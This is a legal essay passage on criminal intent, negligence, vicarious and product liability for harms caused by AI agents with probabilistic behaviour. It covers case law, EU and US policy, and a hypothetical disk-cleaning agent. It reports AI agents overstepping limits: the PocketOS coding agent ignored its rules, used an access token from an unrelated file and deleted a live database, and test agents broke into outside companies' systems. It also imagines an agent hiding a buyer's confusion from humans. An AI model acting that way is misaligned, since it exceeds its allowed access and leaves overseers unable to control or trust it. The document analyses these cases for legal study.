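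The careful manager meets none of the Code's levels of culpability, because she took a justified risk. The careless manager may not meet any either. The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk. The assessment depends on the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct, and what the person knew. One chance in a thousand might be enough if the records are irreplaceable, but probably not if there are good backups. The person's disregard of the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave, which excludes ordinary carelessness.

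Luck still affects the charge. If two managers are equally reckless but only one manager's agent deletes the records, only that manager has recklessly destroyed anything. Endangerment offences avoid this by punishing the creation of a risk, and *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay) suggests that legislatures could extend them to people who deploy poorly controlled AI systems. An existing endangerment offence has already been applied to someone supervising a machine. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026).

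### Wanting a result at long odds

The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", and a person can act purposely however small the chance of success. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits, a court would still find that he directly intended to shoot his victim. Similarly, if the ill-wisher's only launch deletes the records, he has purposely destroyed them. Mele and Moser would deny that he did so intentionally, but the two verdicts don't really conflict, because Mele and Moser use the word for an achievement and the Code uses it for an aim.

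In the other 999 runs, he could still be guilty of an attempt. The Code lets a court reduce the charge if an attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person was a danger to the public. That might help someone who tries to kill by sticking pins in a doll, but it should do little for this man, because he can relaunch his agent every few minutes.

His best protection is that his intent is hard to prove. He typed the same words as the manager, so a court can't tell from the instruction which of them wanted the records to disappear. Courts normally infer intent from conduct and circumstances, and Gervais and Nay note that persistence is one of the usual signs. If he launched the agent, checked whether the records were still there and launched it again, a jury would have much more evidence of his intent.

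Making the order conditional doesn't help him. Suppose he tells the agent to delete customer records only if deleting the old logs doesn't free enough space. Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence is meant to prevent. His condition doesn't remove that harm, though limiting the deletion to records of customers who had asked for it would.

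### The law's version of the wild pigs

A person can want a result, act to bring it about, and get it, but still not be guilty of causing it. *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause* (Robinson, 2015) discusses a gunman who shoots at a man and misses. The man runs away, and twenty blocks later a falling piano kills him. He would have lived if nobody had shot at him, yet lawyers agree that the gunman is guilty only of attempted murder. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code excludes results that are "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on liability.

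The piano case is as hard for lawyers to explain as the wild pigs case is for philosophers. Under the Code, remoteness matters only if the actual result was not within the defendant's purpose or contemplation. Robinson objects that the gunman's purpose was the man's death, and the man did die. To exclude the piano case, we have to treat the manner of death as part of the result. But then a gunman who aims at the heart and hits a lung hasn't caused quite the result he intended either, and a jury must decide whether death by heart failure and death by drowning in blood are the same kind of harm, even though hardly any offence requires an intention about such details.

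Robinson would instead treat remoteness as a question about how strongly the conduct is connected to the result, separate from the defendant's state of mind. (He thinks the confusion helped lead most states to reject the provision.) His solution works well for AI agents because nobody has to work out how much of the agent's route the ill-wisher had in mind. The deletion was improbable, but it resulted directly from the ill-wisher launching the agent. The connection would be remote if the agent had only removed old logs, and an administrator hurrying to investigate had tripped over a cable and destroyed the disk.

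Some states give more weight to other people's choices. New Jersey also excludes results too "dependent on another's volitional act", as Justia's *Causal relationship between conduct and result* shows. According to the commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-215*, Hart and Honoré suggested that a code should deal separately with natural events and other people's volitional conduct. "Another" presumably means another person, and an AI agent isn't a person in law, so the ill-wisher probably couldn't rely on New Jersey's exclusion by arguing that the deletion was the agent's own volitional act. He would have a better argument if he had asked a human administrator to free some space and she had decided on her own initiative to destroy the records.

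### Virtual certainty

English judges have mostly declined to define intent. In *Moloney* (1985), a soldier had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge advised trial judges to leave the meaning of intent to "the jury's good sense" (quoted in Ashton).

That advice is less helpful when a defendant says he wanted something else. In *Nedrick* (1986), a man poured paraffin through a woman's letterbox and set it alight, and a child died. He said he had only meant to frighten the woman. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could infer intent only if death or serious injury had been a virtual certainty and he had realised this. The House of Lords confirmed the test in *Woollin* (1998), in which a father had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The trial judge had told the jury it was enough that the father realised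 there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

The American Code treats a similar state of mind as its second level of culpability. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a campaigner who blows up a factory that uses child labour. She would prefer not to hurt the night guard but is practically certain that he will die, so she kills him knowingly.

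Odds therefore matter mainly for results that a person didn't want. The ill-wisher can intend a deletion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but for the manager to intend one, it would have to be almost certain. Even a year of nightly runs on ten servers, with a 97 percent chance of at least one deletion, might not be enough, because the English test allows for an unforeseen intervention, and the 3 percent chance that nothing goes wrong isn't one. She would also have to realise how high the risk was.

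### When somebody is certain to be harmed

A developer that sells the disk-space agent to many customers can be practically certain that some of them will lose records, though any single sale is unlikely to lead to a loss. Whether the developer causes those losses *knowingly* therefore depends on whether we describe its act as one release or as many sales, and the Code's definition doesn't specify which description to use.

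The owner of a large construction project may know that some workers will die before it is finished, but courts rarely treat such an owner as having knowingly killed them. Kenneth Simons broadly defends this treatment in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He argues that almost any activity will harm someone if it continues long enough or on a large enough scale, and that exposing each person to a small risk doesn't become worse because more people are exposed. Knowingly concentrating a high risk on one person is usually much harder to justify. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* would similarly treat knowledge that harm is nearly certain as intent only when the harm is to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a limited area.

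Not knowing who the victim will be can't explain the whole difference. Suppose someone leaves a poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf to prove that the shop's checks are poor. He doesn't know who will drink from it, but if he is practically certain that somebody will, he knowingly poisons whoever does.

Justification seems to explain more. The definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, but the definition of knowledge has no such limit. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, every large hospital and carmaker would count as knowingly killing people and need a separate defence. If a court treats the developer's case as possible recklessness, it can weigh the justification without a separate defence.

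### Choosing not to know

The doctrine of wilful blindness limits a company's ability to avoid liability by not finding out how often its agent fails. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist. In *Global-Tech* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must also have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact.

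Gervais and Nay argue that because developers can stress-test their agents, failing to do so in high-risk settings may support an inference that they were aware of the danger. That inference is too strong if nobody suspected a problem. An executive is wilfully blind if engineers tell her that a new version very probably has a bug that deletes records, and she cancels the test that would confirm it. An executive who never thought of ordering a test may be negligent, but she hasn't avoided confirming a suspicion.

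The Code's rule also covers only facts that already exist. A court could find that the first executive knew about the bug, but not necessarily that the executive knew it would destroy anyone's records. If the bug deletes records in one run in a hundred, no single run is practically certain to do so. The prosecutor would then have to rely on statistical knowledge or prove only recklessness.

### Innocent agents

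People can commit crimes through others who don't realise what they are doing. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, which Krook describes, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child through his wife, an innocent agent.

Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent because it can carry out complicated plans but can't have a guilty mind. The innocent-agent doctrine fits the ill-wisher, except that the Code's rule applies to someone who causes an innocent or irresponsible *person* to act, and an AI agent isn't a person. But prosecutors may not need the doctrine. Ashton compares a system that simply does what its owner tells it to with a hammer, and someone who smashes a window with a hammer has smashed it himself.

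Either way, the principal must have the state of mind that the offence requires. The careful manager, unlike the ill-wisher, doesn't have it, so she can't be guilty of purposely destroying data just because her agent destroyed some.

The position is less clear when an agent goes further than a criminal asked. Suppose the criminal tells it to delete one customer's record and it wipes the entire database. Krook says that users are responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court rejected that decision's approach in *Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent. The change matters to people who use agents with known failure rates, because they can foresee many results they don't want.

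### Whether a company "intentionally accesses" a computer

Ashton cites a view that the doctrine of innocent agency doesn't suit offences that concern an act more than its result. One US federal offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system can't meet the mental requirement. If an agent breaks into a computer unprompted, a prosecutor therefore has to show that a person or company intended the access.

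In 1986, Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the unauthorized-access provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to exclude people who enter someone else's files by mistake. On the published facts of the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to identify anyone at OpenAI who intended unauthorized access, since the company meant the attacks to stay inside the test. American courts sometimes attribute the combined knowledge of different employees to their company, but combining what employees know doesn't create an intention that none of them had.

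In the four runs in which Anthropic's models attacked a real company instead of a fictional one, Anthropic did intend a break-in, but only into a system it believed was part of the test. Under the general rule in the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the required state of mind, and this mistake seems to do so.

The answer could change if a company discovered that its agents were entering outsiders' systems and let them continue. The company might then be practically certain that more break-ins would follow, and it could hardly call them inadvertent.

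### Contracts and the programmer's mind

Private intent matters much less in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Gervais and Nay explain that American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. The decision to deploy the system for such transactions supplies the necessary intent.

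Suppose the manager lets her agent buy cloud storage, and in one run out of 1,000 it agrees to pay for ten years instead of ten months. If she authorised it to make that type of purchase, or led the seller to reasonably believe she had, the contract probably binds her. Agency law generally makes principals bear the risk of how their agents use the discretion the principals give them.

States of mind matter again when one party makes a mistake and the other knows it. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when the program lacked enough market data. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine caused such a shortage, and the exchange's software bought ether at that price on behalf of other customers. Quoine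 cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that they would be. But programs made the trades, and no human was thinking about them at the time, so the majority examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not put the price in the program knowing that only mistaken buyers would accept it, and it upheld the contracts.

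The court in *Quoine* relied on the program being deterministic, so it didn't have to decide how to treat one that samples its answers. Randomness is only part of the difficulty, because a language model with a fixed seed and fixed conditions is also deterministic, yet its developers still can't predict what price it will offer. The programmer's thoughts were relevant in *Quoine* because he had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, whereas a price set by an AI agent may not have been chosen by anyone.

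A court would first have to decide whether to consider the state of mind of the model's developer, the business that deployed it, or the employee who gave the instruction. Any of them might know only the probability of an outcome. Suppose a seller knows that one price quotation in 1,000 is absurdly high and that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. It is unclear whether the seller knows of *this* buyer's mistake, just as it is unclear whether a developer knowingly harms the few customers who lose their records. The agent might write in its working notes that the buyer seems confused, then complete the sale without any human finding out.

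Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. That test would be easier to apply to an AI agent because it doesn't require anyone to have thought about the price in advance.

### Four proposals

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They say the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or hold someone to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. The second approach avoids having to determine a machine's state of mind. But reasonableness can't replace intent altogether, because the manager and the ill-wisher launch the same agent with the same words and impose the same risk. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the ill-wisher is a human with his own intentions, so ordinary criminal law still applies to him.

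Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while keeping people responsible for it. They propose five factors: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and where it is deployed. In an experiment, they gave an agent a task and made its tools fail in various ways. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal.

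Gervais and Nay answer the objection that this makes the system a legal person in all but name by saying that the conduct counts as the company's and the system itself gets no rights or duties. A greater problem is that their factors describe the system and its setting, so a court can't use them to decide which particular results to treat as intended. The disk-space agent would score much the same in the run that deletes customer records as in the 930 that go as planned. Gervais and Nay call AI behaviour "decidedly not random", which may be true of an agent's goals but isn't true of all its results. Counting opacity in favour of intent is also strange, since being unable to explain an event is usually a reason to doubt that anyone meant it.

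Mukherjee and Chang look for human fault in the system's design, treating its goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of care. For example, training a system to get around copyright protections would suggest an intent to infringe, while training it to maximise engagement "at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence. In their view, nobody is at fault if a reasonable developer couldn't have foreseen the harm and poor safeguards didn't contribute to it.

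The main objection is that a system may predict risks that no person knows about. If the agent logs a warning about the customer folder and nobody reads it, perhaps the developer should have known of the danger, but that is negligence, which is two levels of culpability below knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. Because language models learn from much of the internet, that could make almost any harm foreseeable.

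Krook favours new criminal liability for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and strict criminal liability, without proof of a guilty mind, for users when the risks are common knowledge. To support this, he assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of these 20 cases, the party is clearly liable in one, liable in ten if they have the required state of mind, and not liable in nine. But five of the 20 cases concern the AI agent itself, which he doesn't think the law should punish. He also finds a user not liable when their agent starts a pyramid scheme after being told to make "lots of money", because the user didn't intend a crime. Recklessness might be enough, though, if the user knew the agent was likely to do something like that.

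Strict liability could also make the careful manager a criminal. Krook concedes that users could hardly know an agent was dangerous if it misbehaved only randomly and sporadically. A published failure rate would remove that excuse, even for a manager who had taken every reasonable precaution. If liability depended on whether she personally knew the rate, she could reduce her legal risk by not reading it.

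## Liability that does not depend on intent

A civil court could make the careful manager pay for lost records without convicting her of a crime. Unlike criminal courts, which punish wrongdoers, civil courts mostly decide who bears a loss, and they often do so without asking whether anyone intended it.

Most civil claims about accidents are negligence claims. The person suing has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused them a foreseeable kind of harm. Ordinary carelessness is enough, whereas even the lowest level of criminal culpability requires a gross departure from normal standards.

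### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In 1951, furnace oil from a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and did great damage. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Australia, accepted that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The company that had chartered the ship could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of harm, so the company didn't have to pay for the fire damage.

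*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had the opposite outcome. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp might burn himself, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

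The rule suits sampled results well. Nobody can predict which series of tokens will lead an agent to delete customer records, but the rule doesn't require a court to ask whether anyone could. If the manager could foresee that an agent with access to the customer folder might destroy its contents, the loss is of a foreseeable kind, whether the agent mistook the folder for old logs or misread the output of one of its own commands.

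Deciding what counts as a *kind* is harder. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted over a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, which is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*. Similarly, if an agent emailed the customer records to strangers, a manager who had thought only about deletion could argue that a leak is a different kind of harm, while her customers would describe both as mishandling their data.

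A low probability of harm doesn't by itself excuse a defendant. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman in the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls that far about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found that the club hadn't been negligent. But when the owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, the evidence differed from that in the earlier case about the fire, and the judge found a very small but foreseeable risk of fire. In 1966 the Privy Council held the charterer liable after all, because stopping the leak would have cost it nothing.

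### What reasonable care leaves over

The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For most accidents, P is little more than a guess. A company can measure P for an AI agent, though only roughly if the harm is rare.

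Suppose losing the customer records would cost the customers $200,000. Blocking the agent's access to the folder takes a minute and cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100,000, which saves an average of 0.00099 × $200,000 = $198 a run. A manager who doesn't block it is negligent. The remaining risk costs an average of $2 a run, so she isn't negligent for leaving it if the only way to remove it is to pay someone $50 to watch each run.

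That is sensible for any one run. But if she runs the agent every night on ten servers, it still has a 3.6 percent chance of deleting customer records within a year. If it does, her customers lose $200,000 and have no claim in negligence, because she took reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the general problem that negligence may not be an adequate framework for harm by agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

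### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In real cases, the odds of an outcome are seldom known. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest account by anyone involved is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the Cursor tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for trying out changes. When its login details didn't match, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds.

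The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all the data. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower access existed, but accepts that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

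The harm was surely of a foreseeable kind. The project's rules barred the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked, so someone had thought about the danger, as the manager had when she told her agent to leave customer data alone. Under *Hughes*, liability does not require anyone to have foreseen the token in the unrelated file.

It is less clear who was careless. PocketOS didn't know that a token it had created for managing web addresses could delete a database. But Crane also quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere at little cost. Crane lists earlier incidents in which Cursor agents destroyed files despite instructions. These help show that Cursor could have foreseen the harm, but several were public, so its customers could have too.

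Railway had its own warning when a customer lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells the customer that deletion through the programming interface is immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the dashboard. Railway extended that protection to the programming interface within days of the PocketOS incident, which suggests that the precaution took little effort. But American courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

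A language model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it produced an earlier command. Crane treats the agent's written "confession" as an admission, but a court could establish what happened from the record of the command without it.

The rental firms face a further obstacle because they lost bookings and working hours, and nobody was hurt. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence claims, so the firms' rights would depend mainly on their contracts with PocketOS.

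### Answering for someone else's acts

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. If the same rule covered AI agents, the careful manager's company would have to pay for the one deletion in 100,000 runs.

An employer's vicarious liability covers only acts within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver caused a crash by blocking a rival's bus. His employer had expressly forbidden this but still had to pay, because he had been doing his job, though badly. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court found the supermarket chain Morrisons not liable for an employee who had published the pay details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was acting on a grudge against the company and wasn't trying to do its business.

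An agent that moves files to another team's server is like the bus driver, because it is freeing space in a way that nobody authorised. The PocketOS agent is like him too, despite its written rules. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on the test that OpenAI had set them. Acts that an employee does for private reasons often fall outside the job, but an AI agent has no private life, so a court would have to ask instead whether the act was a way, however bad, of carrying out the task. Few of an agent's mistakes would then fall outside the scope of its work.

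The main legal objection to applying vicarious liability to AI agents is that the doctrine requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and that only a person can owe or breach a duty. If software can't be negligent, there is no wrong for which the principal can be vicariously liable.

Gervais and Nay would count the AI's conduct as the company's even when the company did not intend the outcome. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, quote Gervais and Nay's summary that the AI "is the means of attribution, not its target". A workable version of this approach would ask whether a human employee would have been negligent in doing the same thing. An employee who deleted customer records after being told to leave them alone would plainly be negligent, even if they made that mistake only once in 100,000 tasks. The comparison is harder to apply to mistakes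 that no human would make.

The law has long held people responsible for things that aren't persons. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain modelled on medieval English rules about animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, and both have owners who must answer for them. Copies of a freely available model are more like foxes, and a dangerous system outside anyone's control is like a wolf. The analogy answers the objection about personhood, because a dog's owner can be liable without anyone deciding whether the dog was negligent.

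It is less useful for dividing responsibility among several companies. Hilbert thinks agency law handles the relationship between a deployer and its AI system well, but finds it unclear how the law would apply to the company that trained the model. The developer may influence the outcome distribution far more than the deployer does, yet it isn't the agent's employer in any ordinary sense.

### Three rulings

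Courts have mostly avoided the dispute about intent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

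*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) draws on the Air Canada case to argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. But the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, which is negligence, so it didn't have to decide whether a careful airline would also have been liable. Lee and colleagues point out that the case was a simple consumer dispute and that the decision doesn't bind American courts.

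A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business activities, and rejected the defence that users could check them. If a summary is Google's own statement, a court does not first have to find that a separate agent did wrong. The ruling might not survive an appeal. Schneier calculates that a 10 percent error rate would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure is lower, but Google can still be practically certain that it will make false statements every day.

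Hilbert also cites *Mobley v Workday*, and wrongly describes a company that used AI to screen job applicants as having been "held liable". Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use, rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of the case. Assuming that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, the judge accepted that Workday *could* be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. The "agent" in Mobley's argument is the company, so the case doesn't test whether software can be one.

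### A defective distribution

Product liability offers a way to hold the developer responsible. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. The classic example is the one bottle in a million that explodes because its glass has a flaw the others don't have.

An agent's failures don't fit this pattern, because the model that deletes the customer records is identical to the one that removed old logs the night before. Any defect must lie in the outcome distribution, which every copy shares. In the United States, the plaintiff would usually have to claim defective design. Many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which brings back much of the reasoning about negligence. A developer that could have cut the deletion rate a hundredfold at little cost would be liable, but one that had already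 done everything feasible might not be.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, and it is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament, the rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent counts as a manufacturer.

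According to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles but aren't binding by themselves, a manufacturer should still be liable if a product's design allows it to develop "unexpected behaviour" and harm results. Under another recital, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. That conflicts with Hilbert's suggestion that a clear warning about a rare random outcome might shift responsibility to the user.

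A court would still have to decide what failure rate is too high. People would call a kettle defective if it gave one user in a thousand an electric shock, but they accept a higher risk of harm from surgery. The acceptable rate for a disk-cleaning agent presumably depends on what it can access.

Someone whose files disappear sees only one run and can't tell from it whether the agent fails once in ten runs or once in a million. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose its evidence, which could include test results, and must presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect if the harm came from an "obvious malfunction" in normal use. Deleting files that the user had told the agent to keep would probably qualify, though the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

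A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. For sampled behaviour, this defence depends on how much testing was possible. A developer that ran 300 tests and saw no deletions couldn't claim that a deletion rate of 1 in 1,000 was undiscoverable, because 3,000 tests would very probably have revealed it. A developer also normally can't escape liability by arguing that the defect came from an update it supplied after the sale.

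The directive's largest gap is in who can claim and for what. It compensates only natural persons, and it covers destroyed data only if they don't use the data for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deletes their family photographs may therefore have a claim, unless they can restore the photographs free of charge from a backup. PocketOS and the manager's company would have no claim. Purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about financial loss, noting that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent.

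### Who should bear bad luck

Rules that hold careful people liable need a moral defence, because those people aren't to blame. Tony Honoré offered one in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988). He compared acting to betting on how things will turn out. People take credit for their successes, even when luck helped, so it is fair to hold them responsible for their failures too. Honoré thought this fair only if it applies to everyone impartially and leaves people better off over time. He also thought the law needs a further reason to impose liability without fault, usually that an activity carries a special risk of harm.

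The argument fits a principal closely. The manager's company keeps the benefit of the 930 runs that free the space. Her customers get nothing from those runs and never agreed to the risk, so it seems wrong to leave them with the loss from the run that deletes their records. It is more doubtful that the risk is "special", because a deletion rate of one in 100,000 runs may be no higher than the failure rate of ordinary office software or of the employee who used to do the job.

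Jeremy Waldron's "Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss" (1995) shows how liability can be out of proportion to fault. Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, each glance at a sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely, but Fate hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. Almost every driver is careless like this at times, yet only Fate faces ruin. The example concerns negligence, but the problem is worse under strict liability, where even a driver who never looked away could lose everything.

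This also undermines Honoré's condition that people come out ahead over time. Someone who loses everything on one bad run won't benefit from thousands of later good ones. If 1,000 managers each ran the agent once with the folder open, and each had to pay personally for any loss, on average one would owe $200,000 and the other 999 nothing.

Insurance can meet much of the objection, since each manager could pay about $200, plus the insurer's costs, instead of risking ruin. A developer can spread the cost even more easily. If 10,000 customers run the agent once, it can expect about ten deletions and $2 million in claims, which would add $200 to the price of each run, more than most people would pay to tidy a disk. If the developer cut the risk to 1 in 100,000, the addition would fall to $2. Honoré's argument is therefore strongest against those who profit from many runs, who also have the most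 power to change the risk, and weakest against an individual who launches an agent once.

Spreading the cost doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. Honoré's defence of paying is about who should bear a loss, not who deserves criticism, so it is compatible with the view that luck makes no difference to blame.

### The law in late 2026

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies only to civil cases. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced it, as AB 316, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

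The section creates no liability by itself. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault. A plaintiff also still needs a ground for suing, such as the general duty of ordinary care quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The careful manager would therefore still win a negligence case. She could say that the deletion was a rare outcome against which she had taken every reasonable precaution, which is an argument about care and foreseeability rather than the agent's autonomy. But a defendant who quotes the odds also admits knowing about the danger.

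The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault and causation easier to prove. The notice of its withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Claims outside the product directive, including those of businesses like PocketOS, still depend mainly on each country's law.

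A year later the European Parliament was arguing about whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, while the centre-right considered the existing AI Act sufficient. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. The product directive already applies that principle to injuries and damage to private property. Van Sparrentak's proposal would also cover testing and development, since a manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026) also identifies harm before commercial release as part of the dispute in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

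Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has rejected talk of rogue agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at an event in September he objected to "anthropomorphizing" these tools and said that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what people told them to do. Brinsa notes that PocketOS complicates this, because its agent broke its written rules, though it used only access that people had given it. Sampling complicates it further, since an agent can follow an instruction in one run and disobey it in the next.

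Ferguson's remarks aren't law, but they indicate how the FTC may use its existing powers. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* summarises the position by saying that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, and adds that criminal hacking law may not reach as far. In early October, the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers.

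The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent was defending existing law, which in most cases requires fault or a defect, although his words sound like strict liability. In the same report, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody would be liable.

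Two proposals in Congress would fill the gap differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose a standard close to negligence, under which developers would be liable if they don't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under her draft, but not the senators' proposal, a developer would have to pay for harm from a rare bad run that no sensible precaution could have prevented.

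## How oversight changes what a principal intends and answers for

A principal can oversee an agent by ruling out some results in advance, testing it, approving its riskier steps, reviewing its work and keeping records. Some of these measures lower the probability of harm, some change what she plans or knows, and some only improve the evidence about what she planned or knew.

### Ruling results out in advance

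In the nine runs where the agent moves files to another team's server, whether the manager frees the space intentionally depends on how specific her plan was. If she writes "delete only old logs and stay on this server", an agent that still moves the files isn't following her plan, so she doesn't free the space intentionally. But she also can't later say that the danger never occurred to her, because her instruction named it.

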